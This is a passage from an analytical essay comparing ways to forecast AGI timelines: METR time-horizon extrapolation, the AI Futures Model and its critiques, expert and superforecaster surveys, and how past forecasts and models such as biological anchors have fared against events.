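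The index has no AGI level, so a forecaster can borrow a target from METR. GPT-5's horizon was three hours, so a 2,000-hour horizon is 9.4 doublings, or 47 points, above it. That puts the target at 197, which the index would reach around September 2028 if it rose by 15 points a year. This is close to the table's mid-2028 date because both calculations use a 2,000-hour horizon and nearly the same growth rate.

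### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model allows the doubling time to change, whereas a straight-line extrapolation assumes it stays constant. The project draws heavily on METR's data, which it has called the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. The forecast for its first milestone, the automated coder, has three main parts.

1. **The required horizon.** The forecaster chooses a range for the horizon on METR's tasks at which an AI could do all of an AGI developer's coding. It can be far longer than a typical coding job, because METR's tasks are tidier than the work of a real company.
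2. **The changing doubling time.** The model ties the horizon to effective compute instead of to the calendar. Each new doubling may take the same increase in effective compute as the last one, or less, or more. If compute or the research workforce grows more slowly, doublings take longer.
3. **The research speed-up.** As in Davidson's model, AI speeds up AI research. Effective compute then grows faster, and the next doubling of the horizon comes sooner.

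The model repeats the calculation for many combinations of values to produce a timeline. It then goes beyond the automated coder to estimate how soon AI would also match researchers' judgement about which experiments are worth running. Measurements constrain the recent doubling time fairly well but do not constrain the required horizon, which is one reason Lifland's range for an automated coder was so wide.

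When the project rebuilt its model, its forecast moved three to five years later, mostly because of changed assumptions about the research speed-up. In the project's update for the first quarter of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, which moves the forecast earlier. This revision was based on data, and anyone can check it against METR's readings. The difference between 4 and 4.5 months adds up to less than four months over 7.4 doublings, so the remaining disagreement about dates comes mainly from the other inputs.

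In June 2025, a pseudonymous critic called titotal published a detailed critique of the earlier model, which accompanied the project's scenario *AI 2027*. One version of the model assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the second takes 3.6, the third 3.24, and so on. The total never exceeds 40 months, however many doublings are included, so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years, whatever its starting length.

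Under the 10% assumption, the forecast date depends surprisingly little on the measured horizon. Growing from 12 hours to 2,000 hours takes about 22 months. If the starting horizon were 1,000 times shorter, about 43 seconds, it would take about 34 months, which is 12 months longer. With a constant four-month doubling time, the shorter starting horizon would add 40 months. titotal objected that the early date came from the assumed curve, which had little support from data and fitted METR's past readings badly when extended backwards.

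Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but he defended accelerating growth. The main argument for it is that an AGI could handle tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and a horizon with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite. Kwa and colleagues also mention that an AGI's horizon could technically be infinite. This is a good reason to expect the trend to bend upwards at some point if AGI is possible. But the forecast date also depends on whether the bend has begun and whether each doubling takes 10% or 2% less time than the last, and the argument doesn't establish either.

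METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the Epoch index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's systems have gained points on that index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stresses that this share is very uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

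METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Even a forecaster who accepts METR's estimate would count part of the speed-up twice if she simply halved a four-month doubling time, because the measurements behind it already include systems from after October 2025.

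### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check, while real work often involves other people, shifting goals and results that nobody can judge for months. Critics therefore argue that the trend tracks a narrow skill. Witkin goes furthest in *Against the METR graph*, claiming that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

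There is reason to expect a gap, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. Ord points out that an AI learning to run a profitable café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

Kwa and colleagues tested the objection by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes during the task. AI systems did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but they improved about as fast on both. This is useful evidence against the idea that AI systems don't improve on messy tasks. But every task in the comparison was scored automatically, so none was as messy as managing a team.

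Tests closer to real jobs give a mixed picture. Wiblin discusses several of them:

- In OpenAI's GDPval, systems do well-defined assignments from 44 professions. The best ones beat human professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026 graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though by then the graders were themselves AI systems.
- In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation, systems run a vending machine business with $500 in starting money. In a year they went from finishing with about $1,000 to about $10,000. The benchmark's creators think a good human player would make more than $60,000.
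- Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

AI systems are clearly getting better at messy work but are still bad at it. Wiblin's main complaint is that nobody can yet tell whether the gap between their performance on clean and messy tasks is shrinking or growing, because no common scale covers both.

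Records from inside AI companies come closest to supplying one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed its own researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a logistic curve to those figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October horizon is still far below 12 hours, but the increase since March implies a doubling time of about five months, close to the recent METR trend.

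Naam reaches a bleaker conclusion from the same kind of data by requiring 80% success. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes in Google's data and, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes in OpenAI's. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend. The curves above support this finding, with 80% horizons of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, but both values are extrapolated well below the length of the shortest tasks in the figures quoted.

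Both results can be true. Agents are succeeding at longer real tasks while still failing a fair share of short ones, possibly because they lack context or the instructions make sense only to a colleague. A 33-fold gap amounts to five doublings, which would delay a forecast by 20 months if progress on real work matched the benchmark's four-month doubling time. If the 80% figures keep growing slowly, the delay will be much longer.

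Part of the gap arises because METR timed people who had never seen the code before. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI systems' results matched predictions based on the contractors' times. An employer comparing an AI with its experienced staff should therefore expect a much shorter horizon than METR reports. If experienced staff are ten times as fast, the correction is 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the four-month rate.

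### Fifty per cent success and reliability

A worker who failed at half of her assignments would soon lose her job. But METR reports the 50% horizon because that is the one it can measure most precisely. It has too few tasks to measure horizons at success rates such as 95% with confidence.

Requiring a higher success rate delays the date without changing the slope much. Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time for 80% horizons (204 days) as for 50% horizons (207 days). If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, reaching the same target takes another 2.3 doublings, or about nine months if each doubling takes four months. If the logistic curve held up to 99%, that horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% one, and the delay would be about two and a half years. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler pattern, in which the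 chance of failure is the same in each minute of a task. The 99% horizon would then be about 70 times shorter than the 50% one, and the delay would be two years.

Those delays hold only if failures are random, and some aren't. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that when a system succeeds half the time across a set of tasks, it completes about a third of them on every attempt, another third on some attempts, and the last third never. A company can handle the middle third by running the AI several times and keeping a result that passes a check. It still needs people for the last third, and for any task where checking the work takes as long as doing it.

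### Coding and the rest of AI research

The fastest timelines depend on AI taking over AI research, but METR's original tasks mostly test programming. Ord and Wiblin both warn against treating programming ability as a stand-in for research ability. Researchers also choose which questions to pursue, notice when a result looks wrong, and occasionally come up with a new idea. As AI takes over the coding, those activities make up more of the remaining work.

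The available evidence supports the warning. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but at only 35% of tasks launching them. In METR's new suite, AI systems designed evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos would have suggested a better research direction than its staff 64% of the time, but only in cases picked because the staff thought they had chosen badly. Where the staff thought they had chosen well, Wiblin says, the figure was 20%, and AI systems did the judging.

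On the other hand, AI can speed up researchers without replacing them. According to Infobae, Anthropic's acceleration came while its researchers were still using AI mainly as an assistant. A forecaster who allows for no speed-up until AI masters every part of the job will therefore underestimate the pace of progress. It would also be a mistake to assume that excellent coding is enough for full automation, because whether it is enough is the hardest part of the question.

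Ord's full list has 14 mistakes. Several others apply to any forecast built on capability trends:

- People believe that the current benchmark is the last one. AI has repeatedly gone from failing a test to saturating it, only for another missing ability to become obvious.
- They assume that capabilities arrive together, so that superhuman mathematics implies competent management.
- They assume that inputs such as compute will keep growing at the same rate.
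- They forecast what AI could do, then report it as what will happen.
- They quote a central date and drop the error bars.

His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval that runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. He describes such AI as capable of taking over the world and at least doubling the pace of science. Wiblin, who weighed much of the same evidence in July 2026, thought fully automated AI research was plausible by 2028 but saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. Neither disputes METR's measurements. According to Wiblin, answering four questions would settle most of the disagreement: how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself, whether current methods can teach the ones it lacks, how far training on checkable tasks improves performance on messy ones, and how much a shortage of compute would hold back automated researchers.

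## Checking both methods against what has happened

AGI doesn't exist yet, so no forecast of its arrival has come true, but some have already failed, such as Moravec's prediction of human-level AI by about 2010. Counting failures would favour long timelines, because a forecast of 2047 hasn't had time to fail. A fairer check is how well each method has predicted milestones along the way, such as benchmark scores and company revenue. We can also check whether the forecast dates for AGI have moved in ways that a careful forecaster's wouldn't.

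### Researchers' forecasts of single tasks

AI Impacts asked its 2016 and 2022 respondents about the same 32 milestones, including folding laundry, writing a high school history essay and beating the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander graded both sets of answers. By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median respondent had expected in 2016, and six came later or were overdue. The 2016 respondents correctly predicted that AI would write the history essay in 2023.

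The 2022 respondents did much worse. AI had reached nine of the milestones by 2023, all ahead of the median forecast. It had reached a few of these before the survey. For example, a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. ChatGPT reached another five milestones about three months after the survey ended, and respondents had thought those would take between four and ten years.

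The best-known forecasting error concerns simple Python programming. 80,000 Hours says the 2022 respondents expected AI to manage it around 2027. Alexander's table lists their forecast as 2025 and the achievement as 2021, so the forecast was years too late by either account.

Nine milestones arrived early and none late, but this overstates the 2022 survey's bias, because its earliest median date was 2024 and no milestone could be overdue in 2023. Still, respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever arrive that far ahead of them. ChatGPT accounts for five of the nine, so the early arrivals were closer to one large surprise than to several independent ones.

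Respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would master tasks. The correlation between the tasks they expected it to master soonest and the tasks it did master was only 0.1 to 0.2. In both surveys, they expected *Angry Birds* to be among the first, but people were still better at it in 2023.

Alexander suspects that the 2016 respondents were lucky. In both surveys people put moderately hard tasks five to ten years away, which happened to be correct in 2016 but was far too long in 2022. His grading also involves some judgement, as he counts transcribing accented speech and reconstructing a scene from video as achieved in his table for 2016 but not in the one for 2022. Without those two, four tasks rather than six arrived earlier than the 2016 respondents predicted.

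### The superforecaster tournament

The XPT is a better test of expert groups, because superforecasters and specialists answered the same questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that now have answers. They cover AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons.

Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants.

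Averaging helped a great deal, with the participants' median forecast about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The institute also compared the forecasts with two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither formula. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change formula, and none that they beat trend extrapolation. This result favours trends less than it seems to, because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple formulas do well on both.

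Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
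| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now trust the experts more on AI. Multiplying the probabilities in each column makes these results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That ratio overstates the evidence because it treats the four outcomes as independent, when the same improvement in language models led to all of them. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to three.

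The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost much less in 2024 than it did. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. An analyst in 2022 therefore couldn't have improved all the forecasts by assuming that the participants always underestimated new technology.

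80,000 Hours reports that events have also already falsified the tournament superforecasters' predictions about training compute. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to grow by between 6.4% and 11% a year, while Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91%. Even at 11%, spending would take more than six years to double.

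Those errors affect AGI dates directly. Hadshar reports that when researchers put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's biological anchors model and left her compute requirements unchanged, the median date for transformative AI was about 2080, forty years later than Cotra's own 2022 estimate. Much of that delay depended on growth forecasts that proved too low.

### The newer expert panel

LEAP's members seem to be underestimating AI on some benchmarks, and outdated information can't be the reason, because the panel began after ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers their forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a collection of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best system to score 14% in 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems. That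 set may be easier than the rest, so the score isn't conclusive evidence that the forecast was too low. The panel also disagreed widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting a score of at least 60% by 2030.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon also look slow, though nobody can score them yet. The median superforecaster expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2028, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was probably about 2.4 hours in February 2026, which is 1.7 doublings short of eight hours. At one doubling every four months, models would reach eight hours around September 2026. Each doubling would have to take about 16 months for them to reach it in mid-2028, or about 30 months for mid-2030.

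Either the panelists expect a sharp slowdown, or they don't think METR's tasks represent the work they had in mind. If the trend does slow that much, they will have been right to distrust it. For now, this comparison is only between their forecasts and an extrapolation, because METR's tasks are too easy to measure the newest systems reliably.

### Forecasts for 2025

Averaging people's opinions can produce good forecasts one year ahead. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast how far AI would progress by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the results.

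| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

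OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering. o3 raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7%, so some respondents had less of the increase left to predict than the table suggests. Even so, the forecasts were good. The worst benchmark miss was on Cybench, which Epoch AI thinks happened partly because respondents hadn't extrapolated existing trends. Many respondents did extrapolate revenue, but they assumed it would grow two- to threefold a year, and it actually grew about 4.8-fold.

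These weren't typical experts. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Despite their optimism about AI progress, they underestimated revenue by almost half. Their record supports averaging the views of people who follow the data closely, but it doesn't show that averaging any five expert groups works.

Metaculus also has a decent short-range record. Alexander cites the forecaster Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus forecasts beat Laplace's rule by a score of 1.25 across all questions and by 0.88 on the AI questions. The margin may be smaller on AI because AI is harder to forecast, or because the site's AI questions happened to be harder.

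Company leaders are the hardest group to score because they choose when to make predictions and seldom define their terms. 80,000 Hours thinks AI will probably take longer to develop than they expect, but perhaps only by a few years. It interprets their views as a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, which will be easy to check. But if 2026 ends without AGI, that will be only weak evidence against the leaders, because they will have given that outcome a 75% chance, compared with 95% from someone who gave AGI a 5% chance.

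### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contained enough dated predictions to test the bottom-up approach. The project compared them with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It was therefore grading its own work, though it published a spreadsheet of the predictions and results.

They gave each prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. They first estimated the overall pace at about 0.65, and later at nearer 0.75. Most of the qualitative predictions, such as impressive but unreliable AI agents, were on schedule. One exception was the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which was three to nine months in the scenario but which they now estimate at two months at most.

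The overall figure hides large differences:

- **Coding.** The scenario predicted that the SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June.
- **Compute.** Growth was mostly on schedule, although the authors doubted that anyone had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5 in early 2025.
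- **Research speed-up.** AI was helping AI research much less than predicted. A comment on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently from one of the graders, explains that this score is low mostly because the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

The overall grade depends on how one averages. The 15 quantitative predictions have a mean grade of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but seven of them concern compute. The authors preferred to average by category so that compute wouldn't dominate. Anyone averaging expert groups must likewise decide what counts as one group.

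An error in a graph creates a similar problem for the time horizon. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project published by mistake. The model was about right, but the published curve rose too fast and misled readers who relied on it.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 0.75 times the pace, the range is August 2027 to the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project also expects compute and the research workforce to grow more slowly, and with that adjustment it gets mid-2028 to mid-2030.

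This conversion assumes that the later parts of the scenario will be as accurate as the earlier ones, but the later parts require faster progress. The central trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three work-weeks by the end of 2026. Getting there from roughly 2.4 hours in February would take 5.6 doublings in ten months, or one every 1.8 months. The recent trend is less than half as fast. The scenario's accuracy for 2025 is therefore limited evidence for the acceleration that produces its early AGI.

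### Biological anchors after six years

Cotra's model was wrong in the opposite direction, because its projected growth in effective compute was too slow. Figures from Astral Codex Ten show how much each input contributed.

| Yearly growth | Cotra | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in the largest runs | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

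On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall. Correcting the efficiency estimate alone would have cut the time needed to grow by ten orders of magnitude from 18 years to 11. Some of the remaining error arose because Cotra ignored companies' tendency to train their models for longer.

Because the inputs were published, at least one reader, a blogger called Nostalgebraist, was able to notice the weak one in advance. He remarked, almost in passing, on how little research lay behind the efficiency forecast, but he was more worried about whether chips would keep getting cheaper, which turned out to matter less.

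Astral Codex Ten judges Cotra's model fairly favorably, because correcting its growth rates brings its AGI date close to 2030, in line with many current forecasts. But those forecasts are opinions and could be wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much compute AGI needs, and claims that Cotra got this badly wrong. Nobody can confirm either view until someone builds AGI.

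### What the movement of dates can prove

Forecasts can also be tested without waiting for any outcome. A consistent forecaster shouldn't expect to revise her probability in a known direction, because if she did, she should revise it now. Her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance, and next year's news is equally likely to be good or bad for AI progress. If good news would raise her estimate to 60%, bad news must lower it to 20%, since half of 60% plus half of 20% is 40%. If she expects bad news to lower it only to 30%, the average is 45%, and that should be her estimate now.

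A run of revisions in one direction doesn't prove that a forecaster has broken this rule. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will keep improving on schedule next year, which would raise her forecast from 40% to 43%, and a 10% chance that it will stall, which would lower it to 13%. The weighted average is still 40%, because the likely rise is small and the unlikely fall is large. If the odds stay similar each year, she has a 59% chance of revising upwards five times in a row.

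The size of the movement is more informative. A consistent forecaster who starts at 10% can reach 50% in at most one case in five. If she reached it more often, and AGI arrived in half of those cases, it would arrive in more than 10% of all cases, contradicting her starting forecast. In February 2026, Metaculus users gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Their median in 2020 was about 2070, so their chance for 2033 must have been much lower then. If it was 10%, a rise to 50% is surprising but possible. If it was 2%, consistent forecasters would rise to 50% at most one time in 25.

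The detailed history of Metaculus forecasts looks less consistent. Alexander follows the forecast date for an easier AGI question on the site. The date began at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, and then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason. It fell sharply again in spring 2022, when Google described the language model PaLM and DeepMind described Gato, a system that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm. The later releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly moved it.

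One user defended the 2022 revision by saying that PaLM's results were predictable but still removed uncertainty. That justifies a small revision, but an expected result shouldn't move a date by a decade. Daniel Kokotajlo offered another explanation, that major announcements prompt people to revisit their timelines and think them through properly. If so, some of the movement came from forecasters who hadn't previously thought through what they believed.

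The main Metaculus question shows the problem with simply extrapolating past revisions. Between 2020 and early 2025, its median forecast for AGI fell by almost eight years per year. Another year at that rate would have put AGI in the past, but the median rose by two years instead.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is stronger evidence because it appears across independent methods. But the survey respondents, Metaculus forecasters and people building compute models were all reacting to the same few AI systems, so much of their agreement comes from having been surprised by the same things. The rule about revisions also applies only loosely to surveys, since the respondents change. Only 45 of the roughly 740 people who answered the AI Impacts survey in 2022 had also answered in 2016.

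### Always thirty years away

An older complaint is that predicted AGI dates recede as time passes. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) that over a third of past predictions put AI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead. They had only 95 dated predictions from about six decades. People make predictions for many reasons and only some survive in print, so a collection that small can suggest that people tend to pick this range, but can't measure the tendency well.

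The AI Impacts surveys show a milder version of the same pattern. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for a typical milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years later if respondents had kept saying the milestone was the same number of years away, and not at all if they had learned nothing new and kept to the same calendar dates.

Receding dates aren't necessarily irrational. Someone who thinks AGI has a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year can always put the median date about thirty years away without contradicting herself, and each year without AGI is the outcome she thought most likely. The rule about revisions applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2035, so a median year can drift later without breaking it. The long move towards earlier dates since 2020 is more notable because it ran against this normal drift.

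### Which record is better

Extrapolating measured trends has a somewhat better record on milestones than averaging broad expert groups. The XPT is the closest to a direct comparison, and its median forecasts didn't beat a simple trend line. Researchers, superforecasters and LEAP experts have all tended to underestimate AI progress, so averaging their forecasts wouldn't have removed the error. Revenue in 2025 gives another rough comparison. *AI 2027* was about 10% too low for OpenAI, while the median AI Digest respondent was almost 50% too low for three companies combined, though the respondents made their forecasts a few months earlier.

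The advantage comes more from measured trends than from elaborate models. Cotra lowered a measured efficiency rate that was already too low, and *AI 2027* predicted several developments too early. Trends can also mislead, as when Todd forecast slower progress on FrontierMath than actually occurred. Bottom-up forecasters have missed in both directions, but in each case outsiders could see which number was wrong.

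Accuracy on AI milestones is weak evidence of who is right about AGI. Epoch AI found that in the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, differ mainly in this way. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no significant correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. It didn't test for a correlation with AGI dates, but its result gives no reason to expect a different answer.

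More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. If he has affirmed it, the result will favour the experts nine to one. Otherwise it will provide almost no evidence, favouring the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

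## Finding out why the two methods disagree, and using both

The same people's opinions can produce very different forecasts, depending on the method. During the XPT, the 2022 superforecaster tournament, participants forecast how fast spending on AI training would grow and how fast algorithms would improve. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* put those forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a model that estimates when developers will have enough compute for transformative AI, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The resulting probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 53% with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts'. When the organisers asked participants directly, the median answers were 3.75% for superforecasters and 16% for experts.

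Only some participants answered the direct question, but that doesn't explain the gap. Running the model with only those participants' inputs changes its results by about one percentage point.

### Swapping the inputs

Tournament participants forecast how much the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, and how much more efficient the training of image classifiers would become by 2024 and 2030. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute converted these forecasts into yearly growth rates. Participants hadn't forecast how much compute transformative AI would need, so Epoch AI's estimate stayed in the model.

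| | Epoch AI | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Yearly gain in efficiency | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Model's median year | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
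| Model's chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |

(These results come from the May 2023 version of the model, before the revision that moved its median to 2029. Another table in the same post gives Epoch AI's efficiency range as 2.2- to 5.6-fold.)

Spending growth made the most difference, closely followed by efficiency, while the starting cost hardly mattered. Some teams expected slow growth in spending because the largest training runs had cost about $10 million for several years. Others thought a shortage of text would keep models small. Epoch AI extended past trends, using research published after the tournament closed. If its estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in August 2022 is right, the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was already too low when they submitted it.

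Spending has since grown much faster than either group expected, so an analyst repeating the exercise today would reject the participants' growth rates and keep Epoch AI's. But that would settle only a small part of the disagreement, as the next table shows.

| Forecast for 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Model with Epoch AI's inputs | 76% | 76% |
| Model with the participants' inputs | 53% | 65% |
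| Participants' direct answer for AGI | 13% | 25% |
| Participants' direct answer for transformative AI | 3.75% | 16% |

The inputs account for 23 points of the superforecasters' gap and 11 points of the experts'. In both groups, another 40 points separate the model's result from the direct answer about AGI.

### Three readings of the gap

The participants may have rejected the model. Hadshar thinks they very likely would have, judging by their comments during the tournament. The Direct Approach assumes that AI will be transformative once developers have enough compute, and a forecaster can doubt that without contradicting herself. If the superforecasters had accepted a 53% chance of enough compute by 2070, their 13% for AGI would imply only about a one in four chance that enough compute leads to AGI by then.

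The forecasters may also never have worked through the implications of their own forecasts. Nobody showed them the model's result and asked them to explain the difference. The direct questions came from a post-tournament survey that offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion between forecasters. Some of the answers contradicted one another, so the 3.75% figure may not have reflected a firm view.

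The direct question also set a stricter threshold than Epoch AI's model, because it defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The model forecasts when AI will reach human level on a transformative task, such as scientific research. AI could reach that level years before the economy grew that fast, or without the economy ever growing that fast. The survey's AGI question was probably stricter than the model too, because it required AI to replace all human labour cheaply or to change the world as profoundly as that would.

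The tournament's forecasts for "advanced AI" support this last reading. The definition of advanced AI included a two-hour adversarial Turing test, and the Direct Approach also depends on whether a judge can tell a machine from a human. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and the model's median with their inputs was 2065. The experts' median was 2046, and the model's median with their inputs was 2052. Part of that agreement may be luck, since the definitions still differ. But the agreement suggests that the participants disagreed with the model less about when AI could pass for a human than about what would happen next.

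### The same exercise with biological anchors

Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, repeated the comparison with Cotra's model. Here the superforecasters' forecasts replaced three growth rates.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Years for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
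| Years for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |

With these inputs, the chance that a developer could afford the necessary compute by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%. The chance by 2070 was about 35%, again far above the 3.75% the superforecasters gave directly. The median date moved to about 2090, although a companion post puts it at about 2080.

The superforecasters expected faster efficiency gains than Cotra did, and efficiency turned out to be her largest error. That doesn't necessarily mean they understood the subject better, because they were forecasting image classifiers up to 2030, while Cotra was forecasting progress towards transformative AI up to 2100.

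Some inputs differ because the questions asked about different quantities. The superforecasters' estimate of how much computation a dollar would buy was about a fifth of Cotra's. But the tournament asked about the retail price of a chip, while Cotra assumed that large companies pay a third to a half of that price. Hadshar attributes most of the difference to this.

The two exercises also show how much the choice of model matters. Forecasts from the same superforecasters led to a 53% chance by 2070 in one model and 35% in the other. The biological anchors exercise also used their hardware forecasts, but much of the 18-point difference probably comes from parts of the models the superforecasters didn't supply, especially the compute requirement.

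### Turning the comparison into a procedure

An analyst can use the same steps whenever a model and a group of forecasters disagree.

1. Put the group's inputs into the model one at a time and record how far each moves the result. Check the most important ones against current data.
2. Compare the model with the group's answer to the question closest to the model's target. If there isn't one, ask it.
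3. Ask the group for a forecast that assumes the model's inputs are correct. If the XPT superforecasters had known that spending would grow by 60% a year, would their 13% have become 15% or 50%? Nobody asked them.
4. List the disputes that remain, with an observation that would change each side's mind.

The size of each step's effect can depend on the order in which the steps are taken. Faster spending growth hardly changes the forecast if the compute requirement is already within reach, but can change it a lot if the requirement is far away. The points assigned to each cause are therefore rough.

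### The disputes that remain

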